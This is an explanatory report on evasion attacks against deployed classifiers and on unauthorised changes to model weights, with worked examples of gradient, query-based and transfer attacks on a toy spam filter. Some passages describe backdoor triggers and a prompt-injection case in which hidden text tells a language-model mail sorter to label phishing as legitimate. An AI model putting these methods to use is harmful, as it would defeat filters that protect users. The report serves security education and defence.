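# Evasion Attacks on Deployed Classifiers and Write Access to Model Weights

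## Classifiers, weights and what an attacker can control

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An email filter sorts messages into "phishing" and "legitimate", and a car's camera system sorts road signs into "stop", "speed limit" and so on. People and machines act on these answers, so somebody usually stands to gain from a wrong one. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the deployed classifier gets wrong, without changing the classifier. An attacker with write access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, can change those instead, and the classifier may then fail on inputs that nobody has altered.

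Evasion and weight tampering (any unauthorised change to a trained model's weights) can produce the same wrong answer, but they require different access and different defences. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing such attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves out break-ins to the underlying computers, which belong to ordinary cybersecurity. Weight tampering doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the attacker may need a conventional break-in to make the change but also needs some knowledge of machine learning to choose it.

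### From an input to a decision

Before a classifier can label an email, software has to turn the message into a list of numbers, called features. One feature might count the links, and another might be 1 if the subject line contains "!!!" and 0 if it doesn't. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) represents a classifier as a function from such lists to labels.

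SpamAssassin is an open-source email filter, so anyone can inspect how it scores messages. Its features are rules that a message either matches or doesn't, and every rule has a score. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* works through a spam message that a 2003 version of the filter let through. The message matched six rules. Exclamation marks in the subject added 0.65, and a body written only in HTML added 0.32. Three more rules about HTML added 0.1 each, and an undecided result from the filter's word statistics added 0.001. The total was 1.271, which the filter reported as 1.3. The server's administrator had set the spam threshold at 9, so the message got through. The default threshold is 5, according to the Apache SpamAssassin manual for version 4.0.2.

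Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, writes the same sum in its general form:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the features, the w's are the weights, and the constant b is the bias. From here on, "weights" includes the bias. f(x) is the message's score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Requiring the rules to add up to at least 5 is the same as setting b to −5 and requiring at least 0, so someone who can edit the threshold has the same power as someone who can edit the bias.

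Many classifiers report a probability instead of a raw sum. Stern's program converts the score to a probability with the function y = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and maps a score of 0 to exactly 0.5. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a model rates 0.99 and 0.51 likely to be spam. A threshold of 0.5 flags both emails, while a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false positives (legitimate mail in the spam folder) and more false negatives (spam in the inbox). Spammers want false negatives, but some attackers want false positives. In an example from Suciu and colleagues, a software maker hopes that a malware detector will block a competitor's harmless app.

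The inputs whose score falls exactly on the threshold form the decision boundary. If the score is a weighted sum, the boundary is flat. A neural network chains many weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, so its boundary can bend. A large network may have billions of weights, all stored as numbers in a file or in memory.

### Training and deployment

Training is the search for weights that reproduce known answers. Stern's program is one example. Suppose a message that people have labelled as spam matches three rules, and the half-trained filter gives it a probability, y, of 0.5. The program computes an error term, y × (1 − y) × (correct answer − y), or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It multiplies that by a learning rate, 2 by default, and divides by the number of matched rules plus one. It then adds the result, 0.0625, to the weight of each matched rule, so the same message will score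 a little higher next time. The same calculation lowers the weights when a legitimate message scores too high. By default the program makes fifteen passes through the shuffled training messages, which took about 15 seconds of processor time on a 2004 desktop machine.

In the textbook picture, the filter stops learning once it is deployed and applies fixed weights to new, unlabeled messages. Vassilev and colleagues base their taxonomy on this division between training and deployment. They place poisoning, which corrupts what the model learns, at training and evasion at deployment.

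In working filters, the division between controlling inputs and controlling weights is less clear. Kumaran, a Google product manager, writes in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that the company's filters learn from user actions such as marking a message as spam. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, a language model that Google added to Gmail's defences also reviews users' spam reports. Incoming mail can therefore become training data, and a person who only sends mail may have some slight, indirect influence on future weights, though this falls far short of being able to set them.

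### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe an attacker by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues classify goals using the usual division in computer security. An attacker who corrupts a filter until it sends half of everyone's mail to the spam folder is attacking availability, which is users' timely and reliable access to the service. An attacker who gets one fraudulent invoice delivered while the filter otherwise works normally is attacking integrity. Extracting the weights, or private messages from the training set, is an attack on confidentiality, although the NIST taxonomy lists it under "privacy". Evasion is an integrity attack, and so is weight tampering when the attacker wants particular wrong answers rather than a broken filter.

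The field labels attackers white-box, grey-box or black-box according to what they know, but definitions of these terms differ. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and collect answers. Everything in between is grey-box. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, requires a white-box attacker to know only the architecture and parameters. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights but has never seen its training data is therefore a white-box attacker under the survey's definition and a grey-box attacker under NIST's. It is safer to state what the attacker can read than to rely on the label.

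For capability, the NIST taxonomy has six entries. The examples in the last column apply them to an email filter.

| NIST's term | What it means | With an email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies some training samples | Getting chosen messages into the collection from which the filter learns |
| Model control | The attacker controls the model's parameters | Overwriting the filter's weights |
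| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Rewording a message before sending it |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of training samples | Planting a message that the filter's staff will label themselves |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | Slipping a change into an open-source library |
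| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and receives the model's predictions | Mailing one's own account and seeing which folder the message reaches |

"Label limit" is an odd member of the list because it restricts the attacker. "Testing data" is a slightly misleading name, because it covers live inputs as well as samples in a laboratory test. This report uses "input control" to mean testing data control. Model control corresponds loosely to write access, the ability to change some or all of the weights that the deployed system uses. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate model control with an attacker who inserts hidden behaviour into a model, and with one who sends malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model together. Their examples don't include overwriting a file on a server, but their glossary defines the capability as control of the model's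 parameters, which is broad enough to include it.

The table has no row for read access, the ability to see the weights without changing them. Vassilev and colleagues count it as attacker knowledge. They add that it may be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker can't modify anything.

### One email filter, three forms of access

A person who sends an email to a Gmail user has only input control, and even that is partial. The sender chooses the words, links and attachments, but Kumaran lists other signals that Gmail's filters use, including characteristics of the sending IP address, the domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself, and feedback from users. A spammer can rent a new address or register a new domain, but can't as easily change other people's complaints. Suciu and colleagues account for this in their attacker model by listing the features an attacker can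 read separately from those the attacker can modify. They point out that the features the attacker can't modify can cancel out the effect of the ones the attacker changes.

Read access without write access is common because publishing a model grants it. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that the filter's active rules and scores are in a public repository, so anyone, including a spammer, can look up the score for three exclamation marks. Looking it up doesn't change the copy on a particular company's mail server. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models, "read" tokens let a program download a model and "write" tokens also let it change the repository, according to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*. Someone who downloads a model can edit the download, but that isn't write access in the relevant sense, because the victim's system keeps using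 its own copy.

An administrator can double SpamAssassin's score for exclamation marks by adding one line to a configuration file, with the rule's name and its new values. (In the 2003 example, this would have raised the message's score from about 1.3 to about 1.9, still far below 9.) A line in the site-wide file affects all the server's mail, while a line in one user's preferences affects only that user's mail. Administrators have legitimate reasons to change scores, and Apache SpamAssassin recommends it for, say, a hospital whose ordinary mail is full of drug names. An intruder with write access to the same file could make the same edit maliciously.

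On Hugging Face, anyone who can change a model's weights can also read them, because a write token includes the powers of a read token. Cloud storage can separate the two. According to Google Cloud's *IAM permissions for Cloud Storage*, replacing an existing file requires the "create" and "delete" permissions, while reading its contents requires "get". An account with only "create" and "delete" could overwrite a file of weights without ever having seen it. Unless the attacker had a copy of the model from somewhere else, they could replace the whole file but not make a small, careful edit to it. The replacement would affect the deployed filter only if the filter loads its weights from that file.

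An attacker who can write to a classifier's weights can't necessarily control its inputs. This is easy to miss with email filters, because almost anyone can send an email. But suppose a company filters only messages between its own staff and keeps the filter's weights with an outside storage provider. A thief with the storage credentials could replace the weights and still have no way to send a message through the filter. The thief could only change how the filter treats other people's mail.

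So a defender has to check each form of access separately and also consider that attackers can pool their access. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe one way this could happen. An attacker searching for an input that fools a model sends it many queries and usually discards the failed ones. A second attacker needs those queries and their answers to train an imitation of the model, so the two could trade or split the cost of the queries. Neither starts with read access to the weights, but the imitation gives them a rough substitute for it.

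In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how often outsiders get any of this access in practice. They concluded that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do, for instance by allowing too many queries. They recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so their sample was not random. Their finding is still a good reason to check what access any attack assumes.

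### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Real filters have too many weights to follow with a pencil. A linear classifier with three features is enough to show what each form of access can do, and the same one will serve for all the later calculations. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 2) and its bias is b = −6:

score = w·x + b = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 6

A positive score means "malicious" and a negative score means "legitimate". Each feature is centred, meaning that it measures how far a message lies above or below the average for ordinary mail, so it can be negative. A one-point rise in the first or third feature adds 2 to the score, while a one-point rise in the second, which is a sign of legitimate mail, subtracts 1.

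Three messages will recur: the attacker's own message, x = (2, 3, 6); someone else's malicious message, z = (6, 0, −2); and a legitimate message, u = (1, 2, 1).

- score of x = 2·2 − 3 + 2·6 − 6 = 4 − 3 + 12 − 6 = 7
- score of z = 2·6 − 0 + 2·(−2) − 6 = 12 − 0 − 4 − 6 = 2
- score of u = 2·1 − 2 + 2·1 − 6 = 2 − 2 + 2 − 6 = −4

The classifier gets all three right, but by different margins. Stern's formula turns the scores into probabilities of about 0.999 for x, 0.88 for z and 0.02 for u. If the threshold were a cautious 0.95 instead of 0.5, z would reach the inbox even without an attacker.

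## What counts as an evasion attack

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to make a deployed classifier get it wrong, without changing the classifier itself. The alteration doesn't change the input's true class, so a phishing message is still a phishing message. The classifier would have got the original right. An error alone doesn't prove an attack, as message z showed at the cautious threshold.

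Evasion does not require write access to a model's weights, or even read access, and the official bodies that publish definitions agree on this. They disagree over which outcomes count as evasion, and much more over what to call an attack that changes the weights.

### The definition in symbols

Let θ stand for all of a classifier's weights together. In the three-feature filter, θ is the four numbers 2, −1, 2 and −6. C(x, θ) is the class that a classifier with weights θ assigns to the input x, and y(x) is the input's true class. The attacker begins with an input that the classifier gets right, so C(x, θ) = y(x), and submits a different input x′ for which

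y(x′) = y(x) and C(x′, θ) ≠ y(x)

This is the untargeted form, in which the attacker succeeds with any wrong class. In the targeted form, the attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance and needs C(x′, θ) = t. A vandal who only wants a car to miss a stop sign can use any other label, but one who wants the car to drive on at speed needs the label "speed limit". The two forms coincide for a filter with two classes because each input has only one wrong class, as OWASP's *2. Input threats* points out. OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security, and the chapter is part of its AI Exchange, a free guide to attacks on AI systems.

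The requirement that the message's true class stay the same is easy to overlook. The attacker's message x = (2, 3, 6) scores 7. Lowering the third feature from 6 to 2 reduces the score by 8 to −1, so the filter classifies the message as legitimate. Suppose the third feature counts the links in a message. Moving the links into an attached document would be evasion, because the message would be as dangerous as before. Deleting the links would lower the score by the same amount, but if they were the only dangerous part, the message would now be harmless and the filter would classify it correctly.

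Researchers often add a limit on the size of the change, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is a small number fixed in advance. The limit is a stand-in for the condition on the true class, since two photographs that differ by a faint speckle presumably show the same thing, but it isn't part of the definition. *Craft Adversarial Data*, an entry in a catalogue kept by the American research non-profit MITRE, describes the usual aim as a change that a human wouldn't notice, but adds that for some attackers this doesn't matter. For example, a spammer can rewrite every sentence of a message as long as the victim still ends up on the fake login page.

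A small change can also alter an input's true class. Vassilev and colleagues describe two research projects on security classifiers, such as detectors of malicious network traffic. Both found that attack methods designed for images don't carry over directly, because they produced inputs that couldn't exist in practice. A malicious program with a few altered bytes, for example, may no longer run and so may pose little threat.

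In the same notation, weight tampering that makes a classifier fail on an unaltered input is

C(x, θ′) ≠ y(x)

where θ′ is the changed set of weights. The classifier's answer depends on two things, the input and the weights. An evasion attack changes only the input, while weight tampering changes only the weights.

All of these formulas describe successful attacks. A crafted input that the classifier labels correctly is still an attempted evasion, so experimenters report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that receive the output the attacker wants.

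### How the official wordings differ

In their main text, Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial examples as samples whose classification the attacker can change to any class they choose. Taken literally, this covers only targeted attacks, but the same chapter also describes untargeted ones. Their glossary has a looser definition, in which an adversarial example is a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior" at deployment time. They are also inconsistent about how large the change is. In one passage they describe adversarial examples as similar to the original, while in another they say only that the change is often minimal.

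OWASP defines an evasion attack as one in which crafted input makes an AI system perform its task incorrectly. It adds that the model behaves correctly on normal data, which rules out a model that performs poorly in general and one that an intruder has damaged so thoroughly that it fails on everything.

MITRE's *Evade AI Model* covers crafted data that stops a model from correctly identifying what the data contains. It also covers deepfakes, synthetic pictures or recordings of people, when they fool a model that expects authentic data. A deepfake fits the formula if x is the attacker's own face and x′ is the synthetic face of a bank's customer, though it may not look like an altered input because the attacker can generate it from scratch. The true answer for both faces is "not the customer", but the bank's face matcher rejects x and accepts x′.

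AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a government institute's list of twelve types of attack, gives the broadest account of outcomes. Its evasion entry includes crafted inputs that make a model abandon its task or corrupt the explanation of an answer. An attacker who leaves the label correct but makes the explanation misleading has therefore carried out evasion under this scheme, but not under the formula above. AISI Japan and NIST treat inputs that waste computing power as a separate type of attack, while MITRE counts them as adversarial data.

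Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, is closer to the formula. The attacks it requires providers to address, where appropriate, include inputs designed to make a model err, which it calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion".

None of these definitions involves changing the model. The Japanese list is the most explicit, because it records what access each published attack assumed. For evasion, it lists submitting inputs, submitting very many of them, knowing the model's internals, spreading malicious inputs for others to use, and transmitting a hostile radio signal, none of which requires write access.

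### A method and a result with the same name

The word "evade" causes confusion because its ordinary English meaning is broad. Someone can evade a guard by wearing a disguise or by bribing him beforehand. Security staff use the word in the same way, so "they evaded the detector" may mean only that the detector raised no alarm.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that contains both MITRE entries, uses "evasion" in both senses. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's goals, from techniques, which are ways of achieving them. "Evade AI Model" is a technique, while "Defense Evasion" is the tactic of avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software during a break-in. An intruder who edits a malware detector's weights so that it ignores one program has achieved "Defense Evasion" without using "Evade AI Model".

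The ambiguity can waste a defender's effort. A team that hears "evasion" and thinks of crafted inputs will test the model on altered files and perhaps retrain it to resist them. If the attacker instead changed the weights, the team should find out who could write to the model's storage.

### Hard cases

Editing a face matcher's weights so that it no longer recognises a particular man is weight tampering, not an evasion attack, because it changes the weights and leaves his photograph unaltered. This is true even if he then walks past the camera undisguised and so evades recognition in the everyday sense. Later sections describe experiments of this kind.

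Changing the decision threshold is also weight tampering, because the threshold is interchangeable with the bias. This is true even if the threshold is stored in a settings file separate from the model. If an intruder lowers the toy filter's threshold from 0 to −5, the legitimate message u, which scores −4, goes to the spam folder. Raising the threshold to 3 would let z through, since it scores 2. In both cases, the message itself is unchanged.

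Switching the filter off, or adding the sender to a list of addresses that skip it, is ordinary sabotage rather than evasion or weight tampering. The malicious message arrives without being classified, so there is no misclassification. An attacker with enough access may well prefer these methods because they take no knowledge of machine learning, though they may also be easier to notice.

Backdoors are harder to classify. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often activated by a trigger such as a small sticker on a stop sign. When the attacker shows the deployed model a sign with the sticker, the attack meets every condition in the formula, because the weights stay fixed, the sign is still a stop sign, and the answer changes from right to wrong. OWASP lists "evasion after data poisoning" as a type of evasion, but notes that the weakness comes from manipulation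 and is not a natural property of the trained model.

That caveat is a good reason to keep backdoor attacks separate from ordinary evasion, since somebody had to plant the weakness. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs to the deployed model, though they also describe backdoors planted by other routes, such as tampering with the training code. The defences differ as well. Against ordinary evasion, OWASP recommends limiting how often a person may query the model, watching for long series of similar inputs, and hiding the model's confidence scores, all of which make it harder to search for an input that works. It omits all three for triggers, where the attacker who planted the trigger already knows what input works.

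So the definition must also require that the attacker did not plant the weakness. Showing a trigger to the model then counts as the second half of a backdoor attack rather than as evasion. A backdoored model can still be the target of ordinary evasion, for instance when someone who doesn't know about the sticker finds a different alteration that makes the model misclassify an input.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads, also overlaps with evasion. If a company uses a language model to sort its mail, a phisher could add a line in white text telling the model to label the message legitimate. OWASP would call this prompt injection and not evasion, because the phisher supplied instructions instead of manipulated data. The distinction is thin in practice. One of OWASP's own examples of evasion is altering a few words to get an offensive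 message past a language-model filter. Adding "label this as harmless" to the message would require the same access and produce the same wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues also make the distinction less clear by including in their chapter on evasion an attack on chatbots in which the attacker draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters so that the chatbot's safeguards miss it.

An injected instruction that makes a classifier output the wrong class, without any change to the model, meets the definition and counts here as an evasion attack. An injected instruction that makes an assistant reveal somebody's home address doesn't, because there is no true class for the model to get wrong. OWASP's separation is still useful when choosing defences, because keeping instructions apart from data doesn't help against a message that has only been reworded.

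A spammer who rewrites a message by guesswork commits an evasion attack if the new version gets through and the original wouldn't have. The spammer has no gradients or copy of the model and may not know that a model exists, but has a hunch that "FREE!!!" could get the message blocked. This counts as evasion because the definition doesn't restrict how the attacker finds x′. OWASP's examples include a person who chooses an email's words with care.

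Guesswork may even be the norm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images, not by mathematical optimisation. The figure is weak evidence of how common evasion is, because the researchers looked only at uncertain samples and would have missed pages that fooled the detector completely. The uncertain samples went to human analysts, so these 100 had not yet produced a wrong final answer and were, by the strict definition, only attempts. They did come from real criminals, though, unlike most adversarial examples in the research literature.

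### Where changed weights belong

NIST's classification of evasion is clear, but its classification of weight tampering is less so. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as attacks during the training stage, and model poisoning as poisoning through control of the model's parameters. These definitions are consistent if model poisoning means interfering with training, but their section on model poisoning describes attacks that directly modify the *trained* model.

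Suppose an intruder overwrites the weights of an email filter that has been running for a year. This is model poisoning if attacks are classified by the access used, but not if they are classified by timing, because training is over. The attacks that NIST lists for the deployment stage don't fit either, because evasion works through altered inputs and the others either extract information or use queries to disrupt the service. A reader who remembers only the split between training and deployment could easily classify this attack as evasion.

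One can stretch the scheme to cover some of these attacks. In NIST's main example of model poisoning outside federated learning, the attacker takes a finished network, works out a trigger from it and retrains it, which in a sense reopens the training stage. But somebody who changes one number in a file or flips one bit in memory doesn't train anything, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

Other bodies have dealt with the problem more directly. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* uses "direct runtime model poisoning" for attacks that alter the parameters inside the live system, and for interference with the software that carries inputs to the model or outputs from it. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* applies "poisoning" to manipulated data, code, configuration and parameters. MITRE's "Poison AI Model" also covers direct changes to weights, further training and corrupted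 training data, and sets no limit on when the attacker acts. These schemes leave no gap, but they use "poisoning" so broadly that it could describe both someone who slipped mislabelled emails into a training set and someone who stole a server password to alter the weights.

AISI Japan's list has a category called post-training model manipulation. The first edition, in March 2025, called it "adversarial fine-tuning", and the second, in April 2026, broadened it to cover harmful fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), unlearning (making a model forget something) and pruning (removing parts of a network). The category lists only two results, bypassed safeguards and leaked training data, and the studies it cites concern language models and image generators. It doesn't include editing a spam filter to let spam through, though its name would seem to cover that.

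That filter falls under another of AISI Japan's attack types, depending on how the attacker changed it. Editing the model's stored information is model poisoning, which the overview places under both training and the model itself. Corrupting the weights through access to physical memory is a "side-channel" attack. The label is surprising because a side channel is normally an indirect source of information, such as a chip's power use, whereas flipping a bit alters the data. The first edition called the category "Rowhammer", after a technique that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

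Article 15 of the EU AI Act has a gap much like NIST's. It mentions model poisoning only in connection with pre-trained components used in training, which doesn't describe overwriting a file on a live server. However, the article also includes a general requirement that high-risk systems resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs or performance.

"Weight tampering" avoids these difficulties because it refers only to what the attacker changed. It covers an edited file, unauthorised retraining of a finished model and a flipped bit, whatever the attacker's goal. MITRE's broadest category, "Manipulate AI Model", is wider. It also includes changes to a network's structure and, since July 2026, changes to the templates that assemble a language model's prompt, which can alter every answer without changing the weights.

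In this report, "evasion attack" means a crafted input that fools a model in which the attacker has planted nothing, and "weight tampering" means an unauthorised change to a trained model's weights. Weight tampering can overlap with backdoor attacks, since changing the weights is one way to plant a backdoor.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | When the attacker acts | Must the input be altered? |
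|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Input control; queries or read access help | After deployment | Yes |
| Weight tampering | Write access | After training, before or during deployment | No |
| Data poisoning without a backdoor | Control of some training data | Before or during training, including later retraining | No |
| Backdoor with a trigger | Control of training data or code, or write access; then input control | Plants it during or after training, uses it after deployment | Yes, by adding the trigger |
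| Backdoor without a trigger | Control of training data or code, or write access | Plants it during or after training | No, but it works only on inputs selected in advance |
| Switching the filter off | Administrative control of the surrounding system | After deployment | No |

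## Fooling a classifier through its input alone

A sender who can't change a filter's weights has to find a version of the message that falls on the other side of the decision boundary. The sender must work out which direction the boundary lies in, then alter a real message in that direction. Mathematics helps a great deal with the first step but less with the second.

### The shortest way across a flat boundary

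The attacker's message x = (2, 3, 6) scores 7 on the three-feature filter, whose weights are w = (2, −1, 2). Adding a change d to the message alters the score by w·d, so the attacker needs w·d = −7 to reach the boundary and a slightly lower value to cross it. Many changes reach the boundary, such as lowering the first feature by 3.5 or raising the second by 7.

To find the shortest change, measure length in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of the squares, and write it |d|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·d is never larger in size than |w| × |d|, and it reaches that size only when d points along w or directly against it. Here |w| = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so a change of length |d| lowers the score by at most 3|d|. To remove all 7 points, the attacker needs

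|d| ≥ score / |w| = 7/3 ≈ 2.33

The change that achieves this minimum points in the direction opposite to w:

d = −(7/9) × (2, −1, 2) ≈ (−1.56, 0.78, −1.56)

This change turns the message into roughly (0.44, 3.78, 4.44), which scores 0. With a further small change in the same direction, the filter classifies it as legitimate. The other malicious message, z, scores only 2 and lies 2/3 from the boundary, but that doesn't help an attacker who has no control over z.

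The answer depends on how one measures the change. If no feature may move by more than ε, moving each of the three by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by (2 + 1 + 2)ε = 5ε, so ε has to be 7/5 = 1.4. Researchers call the largest change to any single feature the ℓ∞ measure, and the straight-line length of the change the ℓ2 measure. A third measure, ℓ0, counts how many features change, and changing one is enough here.

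None of these changes looks especially small with three features, but images have many more. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each has 3,072 numbers, which software usually scales to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05. Random speckle that moves every number up or down by 8/255, about 3% of the range, would typically shift the score by less than 0.09, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. If the attacker instead raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, all the shifts add up and the score rises by about 4.8. This speckle is no stronger than the random kind but has about 55 times the effect, which is why a classifier can cope well with images from a grainy camera and still fail on a picture that looks cleaner.

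Another possible explanation, which Vassilev and colleagues mention, is that models rely on image features that don't match what people perceive. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that spreads its decision over thousands of faint cues gives an attacker thousands of cues to alter.

### Following the gradient through a neural network

A neural network's boundary bends, so no single list of weights points straight at it. Close to any one input, though, the network usually behaves much like a linear classifier:

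f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. For the toy filter it equals w everywhere, while for a network it varies with the input. Someone with read access can compute it exactly using backpropagation, which developers use in training to work out how to change the weights to reduce the error on a fixed set of examples. The attacker instead leaves the weights fixed and works out how to change the input to increase the error.

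The usual measure of error is the loss J(θ, x, l), a number that grows as the model's answer for x gets further from the correct label l. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, as OWASP's *Input threats* sets it out, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, l))

"Sign" replaces every entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so each feature moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On the toy filter with ε = 1.4, this gives (0.6, 4.4, 4.6), which scores 0, matching the ℓ∞ calculation.

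On a network, one long step can miss, because the gradient at the start may be a poor guide to what happens further along. Iterated attacks therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The best-known is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, l)))

x₀ is the original input and α is the step size. Π brings any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces l with the desired class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t.

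Vassilev and colleagues describe several related attacks. DeepFool uses a linear approximation of the network, so it resembles the score-over-length calculation with the gradient in place of w. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change that is both small and effective, without a fixed ε. A universal perturbation is a single speckle pattern that fools a model on most images and often works on networks of a different design, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it.

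Researchers showed in 2004 that crafted messages could evade linear spam filters, and around 2013 two groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks.

### Measuring what you can't read

Without read access, an attacker can still query the classifier and learn from its answers. Suppose the toy filter returns its score. The attacker submits x and gets 7, then raises each feature of x by 1 separately and gets 9, 6 and 9. The differences from 7 are 2, −1 and 2, which are the weights. The attacker learns as much about the direction from these four queries as from read access.

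For a network, the same procedure estimates the gradient at only one point and requires one query per feature plus one. A single step on a 3,072-number image would take 3,073 queries. Practical attacks reduce this number by estimating the gradient from fewer queries or by trying random changes and keeping those that help.

If the filter returns only "malicious" or "legitimate", the attacker can search for the points where the label changes. Suppose the attacker lowers the first feature by 16, sees the label change, and then halves the interval ten times. This shows, to within about 0.02, that the boundary is 3.5 below the starting value. The same search on the other two features finds the boundary 7 above the starting value of the second and 3.5 below that of the third. Each distance is inversely proportional to the size of the feature's weight, so the weights are in the proportion 2 : −1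 : 2. The attacker needs 33 queries instead of four to find the same direction. Label-only attacks on real networks also work along the boundary, but it is curved, so the attacker has to keep re-estimating its direction.

OWASP suggests that defenders plan for thousands of queries from an attacker who knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many from one who knows everything. Adversarial patches, which are visible changes confined to one area, may take only tens of queries. Vassilev and colleagues give a lower recent figure for attacks without inside knowledge, typically under 1,000 queries. A cautious defender would base query limits on this lower figure.

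| What the attacker has | How the attacker finds a change | Queries to the deployed model, by OWASP's estimates | Queries for the toy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access to the weights | Computes the gradient | Hundreds, or none if the attacker tests on a private copy | 0 |
| Scores | Estimates the gradient from small changes | Thousands | 4 |
| Labels only | Searches for the boundary | Thousands | 33 |
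| A similar model | Attacks the similar model and reuses the result | 0 | 0, but the change may fail |

So read access mostly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, which saves time and lowers the risk of discovery. It also makes the attack more reliable, since the attacker can test an adversarial example privately before using it.

### Borrowing another model's weights

The last row of the table describes a transfer attack. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model that does a similar job and whose weights the attacker can read, and then submits the example to the target.

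The toy filter shows why an inaccurate surrogate may be good enough. Suppose the attacker trains a filter on old spam and gets the weights (2, 0, 1), which miss the second feature and undervalue the third. Moving x against these weights lowers the true score by 6/√5 ≈ 2.68 per unit of length, compared with 3 for the best direction, so the attacker would cross the boundary after 2.61 units instead of 2.33. An attacker who can't check whether x has crossed the boundary can move it further, and a move of 3 units lowers the true score to about −1.

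Surrogates may be public models, models the attacker has trained, stolen copies of the target, or imitations built from the target's answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries that partly coincide. They say that the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity both affect the attack's success.

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues argued that earlier tests of transfer mostly varied the learning algorithm while letting the attacker know all the features. Security companies often use well-known algorithms but keep some features secret, such as a file's reputation among customers. When Suciu and colleagues limited what the attacker knew and could change, an existing evasion attack transferred less well than previous work had suggested.

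The features of an image are its pixels, so a defender has less to keep secret. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on several public versions of CLIP, a type of network that links pictures with text. They then tested the altered pictures on six commercial systems that answer questions about images, without knowing those systems' weights or design. They made hundreds of attempts to get the systems to mistake one person for another or accept forbidden images, with success rates from 22% to 100% depending on the system and the task. Recognising a face and rejecting an image are effectively classification tasks, even though these systems also produce text.

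Zhang and colleagues deliberately used methods about a decade old, so they regard their success rates as a minimum. They add that a real attacker could test several pictures on a private account and publish only the one that worked. Instructions hidden in images transfer between models less reliably than misrecognition attacks do. The researchers say this is because misrecognition exploits low-level visual processing that many models share.

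### Inputs that have to work in the world

All of these calculations produce a list of numbers, but the attacker needs a real object, such as a message. A phisher who knows that the message should have the features (0.44, 3.78, 4.44) still doesn't know what to write. If the features are counts, they can change only by whole numbers, so the nearest version of x that the filter accepts is (0, 3, 4), which scores −1 and is 2.83 away instead of 2.33.

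The attacker may also be unable to change some features. If the third feature is the reputation of the sender's network, the attacker can use only the other two. Their weights have a combined length of √5, so the shortest distance to the decision boundary grows to 7/√5 ≈ 3.13. If the attacker can change only the second feature, the distance is 7, and a message with 7 points of added business chatter may no longer persuade anyone to click. Suciu and colleagues' distinction between readable and modifiable features therefore makes a measurable difference, at least in this small example.

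Malicious software is a harder case, because the altered program must still work and changing one feature can force a change in another. Vassilev and colleagues describe FENCE, a gradient method that preserves these dependencies and has worked against detectors of malicious domains and network traffic. Another research group built Android malware that evaded a detector and still functioned. Audio is closer to images, since a sound wave is a long list of adjustable numbers. Carlini and Wagner made recordings that sounded very similar to the originals but that a speech recogniser transcribed as any text they chose.

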